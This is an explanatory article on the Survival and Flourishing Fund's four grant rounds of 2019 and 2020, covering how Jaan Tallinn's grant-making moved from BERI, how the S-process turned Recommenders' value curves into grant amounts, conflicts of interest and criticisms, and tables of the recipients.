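# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds of 2019 and 2020

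## How Tallinn's grants moved from BERI to a new fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds for charities that work on humanity's long-term survival. It began in 2019 and recommended about $8.3 million in its first four rounds, held in 2019 and 2020 (the total is the sum of the amounts on its grant list). Most of that money came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype. Before SFF existed, Tallinn funded the same kind of grants through a small California charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI).

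Tallinn's main worry among existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, is superhuman artificial intelligence. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traced this worry to his experience as an early investor in the London AI company DeepMind. Tallinn co-founded two institutes that study existential risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. He also gave money to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety in Berkeley. Some of his giving went through neither BERI nor SFF. In January 2018, for instance, he gave 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether, then worth about $434,000, to Faculty AI, in which he already held shares, for work on the risks of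 present-day AI systems.

### BERI and its grants

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and former research fellow at MIRI, created BERI in early 2017 to handle chores for researchers. Most of the people he wanted to help worked at universities, which are slow to hire a web developer for two weeks. Open Philanthropy, a large US grant-maker that gave BERI $403,890 that year, had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. BERI's first outside grant had come from the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations for long-term causes. Critch asked for $50,000, and the fund's manager gave $14,838, all the fund then held. In the fund's *March 2017* (2017), the manager gave a similar reason for the grant, that a body independent of any university could serve several groups and move faster.

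BERI's early work was modest. When the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop at short notice and outside office hours, university staff could not help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. In its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI offered researchers administrative, logistical and technical support, and only "occasionally" financial support. It then had about $50,000 available, including pledges and a $5,000 loan. Its Executive Director was a volunteer with a full-time research job who wanted to spend at most one day a week on BERI.

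Grants to other organizations soon outgrew all this. BERI announced a grants program in September 2017 and committed $270,000 in the first three months. In December, Tallinn donated about $5 million to the program, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which was compiled from BERI's own updates. That was about a hundred times what BERI had when it wrote its proposal. The table lists the grants to organizations in Rice's timeline, which stops in April 2018, and a later grant that MIRI (2019) announced.

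| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | One of the program's first two grants |
| September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | One of the program's first two grants |
| October 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $50,000 | Not stated |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
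| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
| December 2017 | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $100,000 | Not stated |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | Development of the discussion site LessWrong 2.0 |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $5,000 | Symposium on AI and society |
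| April 2019 | MIRI | $600,000 | Not stated |

These grants add up to $1,975,000. About 91% went to two organizations: $1 million to CFAR, which runs workshops on rational decision-making, and $800,000 to MIRI. Critch had co-founded CFAR and worked at MIRI. Another $150,000 went to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, and the remaining $25,000 went to an organization with no such tie to either man. The pattern may mean only that the field was tiny and its two backers knew everyone in it, and Tallinn gave to MIRI anyway. The money mattered to MIRI. Its *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed BERI among the largest donors to a fundraiser that had brought in $2.5 million, and by April 2019 MIRI counted BERI among its largest funders of the past few years.

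The table is surely incomplete for 2018 and 2019. Intellispect's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a summary of the charity's tax filings, lists 18 grants worth $5,923,837 from 2018 to 2022. But it doesn't split them by year, and it may include the money that BERI later gave to start SFF, so it doesn't show what the table is missing.

It is harder to establish who chose the recipients, and by what standard, than what they received. BERI's rule for its services was that the Executive Director, in consultation with advisors, vetted each task for its impact and "replaceability". Rice records no equivalent rule for grants. BERI later described Critch as "instrumental" in making the grants that Tallinn's donations paid for. In January 2018 it incorporated a separate entity, the BERI Support Fund, to create more oversight of grant-making, though Rice's entry on this includes a bracketed "how?".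 The process was most likely informal, with Critch advising and Tallinn agreeing, but it is unclear how they divided the decision.

### The hand-off of 2019

In August 2019 BERI announced that it would give up this role. Griffes (2019), *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, reposted the core of the notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's money or career. BERI planned for one or more separate teams or processes to take over its part in Tallinn's grants to "501(c)(3) organizations", the US tax code's term for registered charities. Critch would oversee the transfer and would probably go on advising Tallinn independently. BERI expected Tallinn to keep funding the reduction of existential risk through other organizations.

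Grants to individuals stayed with BERI, which had a program for people whose projects needed less oversight than a contractor's work would. In autumn 2018 it had held a competition for these grants with Tallinn's money. BERI would continue to administer individual grants connected with its university collaborations, but it had not yet decided whether to ask Tallinn to pay for another competition.

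The passages that Griffes copied give no reason for the move. It may have happened because distributing Tallinn's millions had little to do with the work BERI was set up to do, which was supplying university researchers with contractors. This is an inference, but it fits BERI's history well. BERI kept working with universities, and its tax filing for 2022 lists collaboration with university research groups as its main strategy.

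Within two weeks, on 9 September, Griffes added that the successor, SFF, was now running some of Tallinn's grant-making to organizations and that applications were open. *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th* (2019) offered between $1 million and $2 million in total to organizations working on "the long term flourishing and survival of humanity". Three days before the deadline, a reminder, *Survival and Flourishing Fund applications closing in 3 days*, urged people to apply because few had done so far.

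This call was for the round that SFF labels 2019-Q4. SFF's grant list also has six grants under an earlier label, 2019-Q3. Their recipients presumably did not apply through this call, which closed in October, so SFF seems to have started making grants before it finished taking its first public applications.

SFF's starting capital came from the program it replaced, BERI's organizational grants program, which gave it a grant of approximately $2 million from Tallinn's donations in 2019. SFF spent the money quickly. The grants listed for its two 2019 rounds add up to $1.8 million.

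One later payment makes the date of the move uncertain. In spring 2020, more than half a year after the notice, MIRI announced a $300,000 grant from BERI. MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) repeats the figure and again credits BERI. MIRI had expected $600,000 from BERI in early 2020 and had counted that sum in its reserves. SFF's list for the first half of 2020 shows $280,000 for MIRI from Tallinn and $20,000 from SFF, also totaling $300,000. MIRI may have credited the new fund's grant to BERI, or BERI may have been honoring an earlier promise and the match is a coincidence. Neither MIRI nor SFF connects the two sums, so including both in a total of Tallinn's support for MIRI could count the same money twice.

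### A virtual fund, for charities only

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, arranges for people to evaluate them, and publishes the results as recommendations to donors, who then decide where their money goes. Unlike a conventional foundation, which spends its own endowment, SFF never held most of the money it recommended granting over these two years, because the donors made those grants themselves. In 2020 it was still run by volunteers.

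SFF keeps one account, a donor-advised fund (DAF) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity. A donor to a DAF gives money irrevocably to the charity, which becomes its legal owner. The donor can then recommend grants from the account, and the charity makes the payments. Because SFF had this account, a round could have both "SFF" and "Jaan Tallinn" as sources of money, which SFF calls Funders. SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) treats them as two Funders with separate preferences, and several organizations received a grant from each. But SFF's seed money was Tallinn's too, so an organization with both grants received money from a single donor through two payers, to the extent that SFF's share came from the seed grant.

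The call was open to charities but not to individuals. Raemon, a commenter on the forum, understood this to be mostly because sending money to individuals is far more complicated, both logistically and legally. The legal obstacle for the DAF is section 4966 of the US tax code, which taxes payments from such accounts to individuals.

Many projects that SFF might want to support had no charity status, so an established charity, which SFF calls the receiving charity, could take the grant and administer it on their behalf. BERI had already used this arrangement in 2018, when it paid CFAR to support LessWrong 2.0. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) required the receiving charity to have 501(c)(3) status or show that it was the foreign equivalent of a US public charity. Applicants had to supply its tax number and a link proving its status, and say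 whether it had already agreed to administer the money in line with their plans. SFF warned that applications without a qualifying charity had "a good chance" of being rejected. Grants outside the United States and Britain might be harder to make, but a foreign university could use an American intermediary. Individuals without a charity could apply to a separate program, SAF, through a sister website.

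The charities-only rule restricted who could receive the money much more than who could do the work, so the list of recipients has two columns of names, and they often differ. In 2019-Q4, the money for AI Impacts, a research project, went to MIRI, and the money for Cambridge's existential risk centre went to a charity called Cambridge in America. The organizers also accepted individuals affiliated with a university. One entry for 2019-Q4 is a person, Jason Crawford, with the Mercatus Center as the receiving charity. Griffes, who had wondered in his post whether BERI would still fund individuals, is on the 2020-H1 list (the round for the first half of 2020), with $30,000 to Johns Hopkins University for his master's degree in mental health.

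The new arrangement was more public than BERI's program. Organizations could now answer an advertised call with a budget range and a deadline, whereas Rice's timeline lists no such call from BERI up to April 2018. Grants were also decided differently. In the 2019-Q4 round, six evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, estimated how valuable money would be to each applicant, and a procedure named the S-process combined their estimates with the Funders' own inputs to set grant amounts. BERI was itself a grant recipient in the second half of 2020, receiving $247,000 from Tallinn.

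Tallinn was still the donor, and the S-process's results did not bind him. Funders could adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process had not endorsed. Critch also remained closely involved. SFF says he established the fund with Tallinn's support and co-developed the S-process, while Critch writes on his own site that he designed the system. He was also one of the six Recommenders in 2019-Q4. This was a smaller formal role than "instrumental" suggests he had at BERI, because five other people now had a say in each grant and the Funders could choose how much weight to give each Recommender.

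## How the S-process set the grant amounts

The S-process, short for "simulation process", combined the inputs of Recommenders and Funders in a spreadsheet that SFF was still developing in 2019 and 2020. The 2019-Q4 announcement is the first to describe the procedure, which SFF used again in both rounds of 2020. Jed McCaleb, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency networks Ripple and Stellar, joined as a third Funder in 2020-H1, according to the *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement*, and took part again in 2020-H2.

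It is unclear whether the six grants of 2019-Q3 also came out of the S-process. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety, has a copy of SFF's grant list, whose heading attributes the grants to the S-process and an "Initiative Committee". According to the SFF homepage text copied in the wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, this committee consists of Tallinn, SFF's advisors and two to five anonymous voters, and it makes grants without taking applications. But both copies date from 2026, and the heading covers all the rounds together. Another possibility is that Tallinn and Critch picked the 2019-Q3 grants informally, as they probably had at BERI.

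### Applications and value curves

Applicants for 2020-H2 had until 5 September, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2020) planned to distribute the money in December. SFF asked each organization for a "base amount" that it was fairly confident of using over at least a year. An applicant could add an "ambitious" request for a larger sum, with its own one-page budget. SFF also asked how much money the organization already had, which funders had turned it down, and how its plans would change if it received, for example, half of the base amount. These answers helped a Recommender judge what a second or third portion of money would do.

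Recommenders recorded such judgments as marginal value functions, which are curves giving the value of the next dollar to an applicant at each level of funding. The curves normally slope downward, since an organization with little money will usually spend it on its best plans first. Applicants read on the form that each reviewer who chose to evaluate them would produce "one to three numbers", but the form had no explanation of the numbers.

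Zvi Mowshowitz was a Recommender in the second round of 2021, which he described in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. For each curve, he and the other Recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount at which further money would be useless, and how the line between those two points bent. The same settings probably existed in 2020, because they fit "one to three numbers" if a reviewer could leave some of them at a default. There is no similar hint for 2019.

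Recommenders then discussed their curves with each other and adjusted them as the round went on, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). They could probably do so in 2019-Q4 too, because SFF referred to "initial and final versions" of each Recommender's inputs. By 2021 the discussion had a fixed form, according to Mowshowitz. The group held three main meetings and an optional extra one, voted on what to discuss, and used software that highlighted the largest disagreements. Their inputs locked near the end of the third meeting. Recommenders could also assign value to an imaginary applicant called "hold", representing money kept for a later round.

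### How the curves became dollar amounts

The "simulation" was a spreadsheet calculation, repeated many times, of what would happen if a Funder gave a particular Recommender some money to give away. Funders also filled in curves, each showing the value of letting a particular Recommender direct the next dollar. A Funder who trusted one Recommender more than another could therefore let that person direct more money. Mowshowitz reported that in 2021 the most influential Recommender directed about twice as much as the least influential, excluding money that went back to the Funders.

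The announcements of 2019 and 2020 don't explain how the spreadsheet divided the money among applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) later explained that an algorithm takes turns among the Recommenders, using each one's curves to allocate that person's share. Mowshowitz reports that in 2021 each turn allocated $1,000 to the applicant with the highest remaining marginal value on that Recommender's curves. The published amounts for 2020-H2 are all multiples of $1,000, which is consistent with this method. Those for 2019-Q4 are all multiples of $10,000, so either the first spreadsheet used larger steps or somebody rounded the results.

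In a simplified example of Recommenders spending separately, A and B each have $50,000 to divide among three applicants, X, Y and Z, and neither considers the other's grants. A is excited about X and sees no value in Y, while B has the opposite view. Both think Z is fairly good. The value they see in each additional dollar falls in a straight line as an applicant's funding grows, reaching zero at $100,000.

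| Applicant | A's value for the first dollar | B's value for the first dollar | Grant if A and B allocate separately | Grant if their values are averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | $43,750 | about $29,400 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | $43,750 | about $29,400 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | $12,500 | about $41,200 |

On a straight-line curve, the next dollar is worth a × (1 − x/m), where a is the value of the first dollar, x is the amount the applicant already has, and m is the amount at which further money is worthless. A funds X first because the first dollar is worth 10 there and 6 at Z. Once X has $40,000, the next dollar there is worth 10 × (1 − 40/100) = 6, the same as the first dollar to Z. A then splits the remaining $10,000 to keep the two values equal, giving $3,750 more to X and $6,250 to Z. B does the same with Y and Z, so Z receives $6,250 from each of them. The next dollar to either X or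 Z is then worth 5.625.

Averaging the Recommenders' values first reverses the order. X and Y now start at 5 and Z at 6, so Z receives the first dollar and the largest grant. Z is neither Recommender's favorite, but it is the only applicant they both like. SFF wrote in both announcements that it had instead designed the system to favor grants that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and that the results did not represent the group's average opinion.

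If A and B take turns and can see each other's grants, as in the later descriptions, the effect is slightly stronger. Each sees that the other has already partly funded Z, so another dollar there is worth less. Z then gets about $9,100, and X and Y get about $45,500 each.

The result also depends on how much a Funder trusts A and B. Suppose A and B again allocate separately, and a Funder with $100,000 values the first dollar directed by A at 10 and the first dollar directed by B at 5, with both values still falling to zero at $100,000. A would direct about $66,700 and B about $33,300. X would receive $50,000, Y about $33,300 and Z about $16,700.

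One practical reason to keep the Recommenders' money separate is that their numbers have no common unit. Mowshowitz saw no clear relation between the values he entered and anyone else's. If B multiplied every value by ten, the separate allocations would stay the same, because B's numbers are used only to compare B's own options. In the averaged version, B's larger numbers would outweigh A's, and X would get nothing.

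SFF later gave averaging a small part in the process. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) introduced a "synthetic mean Recommender", which gave equal weight to the curves of all twelve Recommenders and allocated $1.69 million of the round's $19.01 million. Its allocations often differed from those of the real panels. The Future Society, an AI policy organization, got $97,000 from the average and nothing from any of the three panels, while the AI Risk Mitigation Fund got $530,000 from one panel and nothing from the average. SFF describes no such correction for 2019 or 2020, so an organization in Z's position probably did worse then.

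### Final adjustments and the veto

The spreadsheet's output was a proposal that the Funders could adjust. SFF did not publish the figures from before these adjustments, so outsiders cannot tell how much the Funders changed them. The Funders' shares of a grant could differ greatly. In 2019-Q4, CFAR received $150,000 from SFF and $50,000 from Tallinn, while the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, received $10,000 from SFF and $130,000 from Tallinn. These differences could reflect different levels of trust in the Recommenders, late adjustments, or some practical reason for paying from one account rather than the other.

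SFF then published the recommended amounts, with a warning that some grants might fall through for logistical reasons and that others might appear later.

Grants could also be missing from the published list because any single Recommender could veto the group's endorsement of a grant. A Funder who had learned about an organization through the round could still fund it after a veto. SFF promised to show all of its own grants on its homepage, even if a Recommender had vetoed the endorsement, but it made no such promise for Tallinn's or McCaleb's. The lists for these rounds may therefore leave out grants that the rounds inspired but that at least one Recommender strongly opposed.

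The veto was a reasonable way to protect volunteers from seeming to approve of something harmful, but it made the most disputed grants the hardest to find. In 2021, Mowshowitz noticed that if he had a veto and didn't use it, people would take his silence as an endorsement, and he would have felt obliged to veto at least one organization. His group unanimously gave up the veto so that the list could be complete.

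By the first half of 2022, controversial grants appeared on the list with the others, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-process recommendations announcement*. SFF now marks such a grant with one asterisk for each Recommender who wants to disown it publicly. In 2024 the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules, had two asterisks and a recommended grant of $119,000. Under the 2019 rule, either objection would have removed the grant from the list. The institute was on the 2019-Q4 list, so nobody vetoed it then.

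### The Recommenders and their other roles

Five of the six Recommenders in 2019-Q4 let SFF publish their names: Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Andrew Critch, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka. The 2020-H2 round also had six Recommenders, but only Habryka and Rogstad agreed to be named. SFF's current homepage describes the assessors as an independent group whose membership changes regularly, but the known names suggest some continuity in the early years, since Habryka and Rogstad served in both rounds and Habryka served again in 2021.

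It is uncertain how SFF or the Funders chose the Recommenders. Mowshowitz wrote that in 2021 Tallinn approached people he thought suitable, then made the final selection using some chance and rules of thumb, such as including a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning members.

Anonymity lets Recommenders be frank without making enemies, which matters in a field where evaluators and applicants often know each other. But it also prevents outsiders from comparing the evaluators' names with the recipients'. SFF didn't publish the curves either, so a reader of the grant list can't tell whether a grant came from one enthusiast or from several people who mildly approved. Recommenders were free to share their own inputs if they respected the anonymity of the others and the privacy of applicants, and the 2020-H2 form asked applicants for optional permission to publish both numerical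 and written evaluations.

Some of the publicly named Recommenders had ties to grantees. In 2019-Q4, when Critch was a Recommender, CFAR, which he had co-founded, received two grants totaling $200,000. Habryka ran LessWrong, which received a grant in 2020-H1. He had also posted the public call for 2019-Q4, *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*, where he described himself as "helping to disburse" the money. In 2020-H2, when Habryka was again a Recommender, CFAR received three grants totaling $254,000. BERI also received a grant in that round, but four of the six Recommenders were anonymous, so it is impossible to say whether Critch was among them.

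None of this shows that either man recommended money for his own organization. CFAR's grants were for general support, and the enthusiasm for them may have come entirely from other Recommenders. The two men did work closely together, though. They later designed SFF's system for faster grants outside the S-process, according to a copy of SFF's description in the Longterm Wiki's *Speculation Grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund)*.

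Zhu was also on the team that ran the Long-Term Future Fund, BERI's first outside donor, until early 2020 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). He probably already knew many of the applicants, which saves time, but an organization that failed to impress him might have lost its chance with both funders.

The 2019-Q4 and 2020-H2 announcements contain no rule on conflicts of interest, but there was one by 2021. Mowshowitz explained that Recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and the group voted on them. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organization but could not join the discussion of it or give it money. The rule kept Mowshowitz from funding Lightcone Infrastructure, the team behind LessWrong, because he wrote for the site and had a close friend there. He agreed with the decision, although he thought it had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money.

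Mowshowitz also thought that such exclusions matter less than one would expect, because another Recommender can step in. This is true of an organization with several admirers, but in the example above, if A had a conflict over X, X would receive nothing, since B sees no value in it. A strict conflict rule therefore does the most harm to applicants with a single enthusiastic supporter, whom the S-process otherwise helps. That may have made SFF reluctant to adopt such a rule in a field this small, but there is no direct evidence either way about 2019 and 2020.

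### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Mowshowitz's longest complaint was about the incentives for applicants, and part of it follows from the shape of the curves. Suppose a Recommender's money runs out when the next dollar to an applicant is worth half as much as the first. If the curves are straight lines, an applicant whose curve reaches zero at $200,000 receives $100,000, and one whose curve reaches zero at $400,000 receives $200,000. An organization that can really use only $200,000 therefore gets more if it makes a case for another $200,000. Recommenders could bend the curve to compensate, but Mowshowitz didn't think they fully did. The problem probably existed in 2020 as well, since the fund invited every applicant to describe an ambitious request on the form in addition to the basic one.

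Mowshowitz also objected that the process barely distinguished between a Recommender who found a grant unimpressive and one who found it harmful. In the example, X gets $43,750 from A whether B thinks X is useless or dangerous, and B can only try to talk A out of it. He suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see, and first funding the organizations that most of the group would support. The second idea would help applicants like Z. He admitted that the mathematical fixes he had tried to devise all gave Recommenders incentives to misstate their views.

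Mowshowitz's remaining criticisms depend more on the conditions of 2021. The Recommenders had little time, so they relied on existing reputations, and some six- and seven-figure grants received very little investigation. He wanted paid assistants to research every applicant beforehand. He also thought the round had too much money for the available applicants, and that any one Recommender given the whole sum would have returned a substantial part of it. That round allocated $9.6 million, more than the four rounds of 2019 and 2020 combined, so excess money was probably less of a problem in the early years. The early Recommenders may have been just as short of time, because they were volunteers too.

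Mowshowitz worried most that the process favored insiders. Recommenders found it easier to trust people they knew, or organizations with a visible connection to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Most of the money in his round went to organizations that used the movement's name. Some readers disputed his wording. One replied that phrases such as "deeply, deeply wrong" would bias people's judgment, especially as he also considered the movement unusually good by ordinary standards. Mowshowitz answered that an institution can be excellent and still have a serious fault, and gave the National Football League's handling of concussions as an example.

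Mowshowitz had passed on a complaint that ALLFED had miscalculated the yearly probability of nuclear war by failing to lower its estimate as years went by without one, and had not corrected the error when someone pointed it out. ALLFED replied that this was a disagreement among well-informed people, not a mistake, and that the study it relied on already accounted for some of the years without nuclear war.

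## What the four rounds funded

SFF's published records for 2019 and 2020 list 92 grants, totaling $8.315 million, to about 40 recipients. The totals below are sums of the individual grants on SFF's cumulative list, plus Tallinn's 2019-Q4 grants, which appear only in that round's announcement.

| Round | SFF | Tallinn | McCaleb | Total | Forecast in the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | $880,000 | – | – | $880,000 | No known call |
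| 2019-Q4 | $920,000 | $1,090,000 | – | $2,010,000 | $1–2 million |
| 2020-H1 | $650,000 | $920,000 | $250,000 | $1,820,000 | $0.8–1.5 million |
| 2020-H2 | $650,000 | $2,705,000 | $250,000 | $3,605,000 | $2.5–3 million |
| Total | $3,100,000 | $4,715,000 | $500,000 | $8,315,000 | |

SFF and McCaleb seem to have had fixed budgets in 2020, since each contributed the same amount to both rounds. Tallinn's contribution nearly tripled between those rounds, which accounts for the whole increase in the three funders' total. McCaleb's contributions stayed at about the same level in 2021, at $243,000 in the first half and $250,000 in the second.

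SFF's own grants total $3.1 million, well above the roughly $2 million it started with. Either its account received more money later or some of these grants went unpaid. SFF then stopped being a Funder, at least for a while. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists only Tallinn and McCaleb as Funders.

### The forecasts

The results are hard to compare with the forecasts because the calls for applications were vague about whose money the forecasts covered. In *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*, Habryka gave a range of $1 million to $2 million without naming a Funder. The round's total was $10,000 above that range if it covered both SFF and Tallinn, but $80,000 below it if it covered only SFF's account. The range more likely covered both, since Habryka introduced SFF as the successor to much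 of BERI's grant-making, which Tallinn had funded.

The next call had the same ambiguity. *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March 7th* (Habryka, 2020) announced a plan to give $0.8 million to $1.5 million. SFF and Tallinn together recommended $1.57 million, and McCaleb's money raised the total to $1.82 million. McCaleb may have joined after the call went out, which would explain most of the amount above $1.5 million.

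The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) estimated that the round would distribute $2.5 million to $3 million "in collaboration with Jaan Tallinn". It linked to the priorities of "some of the Funders", namely Tallinn and SFF, and did not mention McCaleb. Tallinn's $2.705 million alone falls within the estimated range. Adding SFF's money brings the total to $3.355 million, and adding McCaleb's as well brings it to $3.605 million.

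If each forecast covered all the Funders, all three rounds exceeded the top of their range, by $10,000, $320,000 and $605,000. SFF may have set its estimates low to avoid disappointing applicants, or the Funders may have liked the applications more than they expected to. SFF also expects to exceed its estimate in its main round of 2026, distributing $63.64 million against an estimate of $14 million to $28 million.

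### 2019: six familiar names, then an open call

The 2019-Q3 round had only six recipients, all fairly well established, and all the money came from SFF's account. The largest grant, $280,000, went to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers and encourages many of them to work on AI safety. LessWrong 2.0 received $260,000, the Future of Life Institute $130,000, and CFAR $110,000. The two smallest grants were $60,000 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small research group that studies AI, nuclear war and other threats, and $40,000 for Cambridge's existential risk centre.

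This first list is close to a continuation of BERI's program. LessWrong, the Future of Life Institute and CFAR had all received grants from BERI, and together they account for $500,000 of the $880,000.

The public call for 2019-Q4 changed the list considerably, with 16 of the round's 20 recipients new to SFF. The largest sum went to the Longevity Research Institute, which promotes experiments on treatments that might extend healthy life and has only a loose connection to existential risk. SFF recommended $160,000 for it, and Tallinn recommended $140,000. Slowing aging fits "flourishing" better than "survival", and one enthusiastic Recommender could have been enough to secure the grant.

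| Largest recipients in 2019-Q4 | SFF | Tallinn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity Research Institute | $160,000 | $140,000 | $300,000 |
| Ought | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| CFAR | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Median Group | $50,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| Topos Institute | – | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| ALLFED | $10,000 | $130,000 | $140,000 |

Ought studied how to break hard questions into small pieces that people and machine-learning systems could answer reliably. According to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), the Long-Term Future Fund also gave Ought $50,000 that spring, along with $150,000 to CFAR and $50,000 to MIRI. Habryka and Zhu were both managers of that fund, so some of SFF's Recommenders had already judged Ought and CFAR worth supporting.

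Median Group was a small research group interested in global catastrophic risks and in when advanced AI might arrive. The Topos Institute was new. It applies category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate to one another, to problems in science and technology.

The other 14 recipients each received $110,000 or less. Some were close to SFF's usual interests, such as AI Impacts ($100,000), which collects evidence about the future of AI, and Modeling Cooperation ($50,000), which builds models of competition between AI developers. Tallinn recommended $80,000 for a cross-party group in the British Parliament that represents the interests of future generations.

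Other recommended grants had a less obvious connection to survival and flourishing. SFF recommended $100,000 for Optimizing Awakening and Kindness, a project of a meditation charity called the Center for Mindful Learning, and $30,000 for the Earth Law Center, which campaigns for nature to have legal rights. Tallinn recommended $50,000 for a community space in Berkeley used by rationalists and effective altruists, and $20,000 for Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress.

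### 2020: larger grants to AI safety groups

LessWrong and MIRI received the largest totals in 2020-H1, $430,000 and $340,000. Most of LessWrong's money came from SFF ($290,000), with $110,000 from Tallinn and $30,000 from McCaleb. Most of MIRI's came from Tallinn ($280,000), with $40,000 from McCaleb and $20,000 from SFF.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which develops software for making and comparing forecasts, was third with $200,000. It was followed by 80,000 Hours with $180,000, The Future Society with $160,000, and the Future of Life Institute and GCRI with $140,000 each. The top seven recipients received $1.59 million of the round's $1.82 million.

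Some of the smaller grants in this round were unusual. Tallinn was the only Funder behind the two most unusual, which were $80,000 for Leverage Research and the $30,000 to Johns Hopkins University for Griffes's master's degree. Leverage was an institute that had worked on psychology in a close-knit group and was turning to the history of science after a reorganization in 2019. In 2026, SFF listed $46,000 for a project called *The Inside Story of Leverage Research 1.0*. Metamorphic Group, a limited liability company, received $10,000 each from Tallinn and McCaleb through a charity called Children, Families, and Communities.

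McCaleb made ten grants in this round, of $10,000 to $50,000 each, and nine went to recipients that Tallinn also supported. The exception was $10,000 for the Future of Humanity Foundation, a charity that helps Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2020-H2, Tallinn also supported all five of McCaleb's recipients. Both men drew on the same Recommenders' curves, so the overlap needn't mean that McCaleb copied Tallinn.

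The second round of 2020 was twice as large as the first, and its largest grants were much more concentrated on AI safety.

| Largest recipients in 2020-H2 | SFF | Tallinn | McCaleb | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | – | $779,000 | – | $779,000 |
| MIRI | – | $543,000 | – | $543,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $23,000 | $347,000 | – | $370,000 |
| Topos Institute | – | $151,000 | $144,000 | $295,000 |
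| CFAR | $212,000 | $19,000 | $23,000 | $254,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Research Scholars Programme | $218,000 | $30,000 | – | $248,000 |
| BERI | – | $247,000 | – | $247,000 |
| GCRI | – | $209,000 | – | $209,000 |

The $779,000 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was the largest grant of the four rounds. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded CHAI in 2016 to study how machines could learn from people's behavior what they want. Critch also worked there, and in the next round Tallinn recommended a separate $898,000 for Critch's work at CHAI.

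MIRI and CHAI both work on AI safety. MIRI planned to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, and its grants from that year's two rounds totaled $883,000, equivalent to about 13% of that budget. CHAI planned to spend $2.15 million, and its one grant was equivalent to about 36% of that. The two 2020 rounds recommended $349,000 for GCRI, more than the roughly $250,000 it had expected to spend that year.

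The Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute brought people to Oxford to try out research on the long-term future. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which promotes such research among Stanford students and faculty, received $125,000.

Two of the remaining grants went to organizations interested in how groups make decisions. The Center for Election Science ($44,000) promotes approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, and the RadicalxChange Foundation ($39,000) promotes new designs for markets and voting systems. Generation Pledge ($37,000) asks heirs to large fortunes to commit part of their inheritance to effective charities. Crawford received another $35,000 for his project The Roots of Progress. The smallest grant in the round, $15,000, went to Effective Thesis, which helps students choose useful research topics.

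### The largest recipients overall

About half of the $8.315 million went to six recipients: MIRI, CHAI, LessWrong, the Future of Life Institute, 80,000 Hours and CFAR. The next largest recipients, the Topos Institute and GCRI, got considerably less, and none of the others received more than $300,000.

| Recipient | 2019-Q3 | 2019-Q4 | 2020-H1 | 2020-H2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | – | – | $340,000 | $543,000 | $883,000 |
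| CHAI | – | – | – | $779,000 | $779,000 |
| LessWrong | $260,000 | – | $430,000 | – | $690,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | $130,000 | – | $140,000 | $370,000 | $640,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | $280,000 | $110,000 | $180,000 | – | $570,000 |
| CFAR | $110,000 | $200,000 | – | $254,000 | $564,000 |
| Topos Institute | – | $150,000 | – | $295,000 | $445,000 |
| GCRI | $60,000 | $30,000 | $140,000 | $209,000 | $439,000 |

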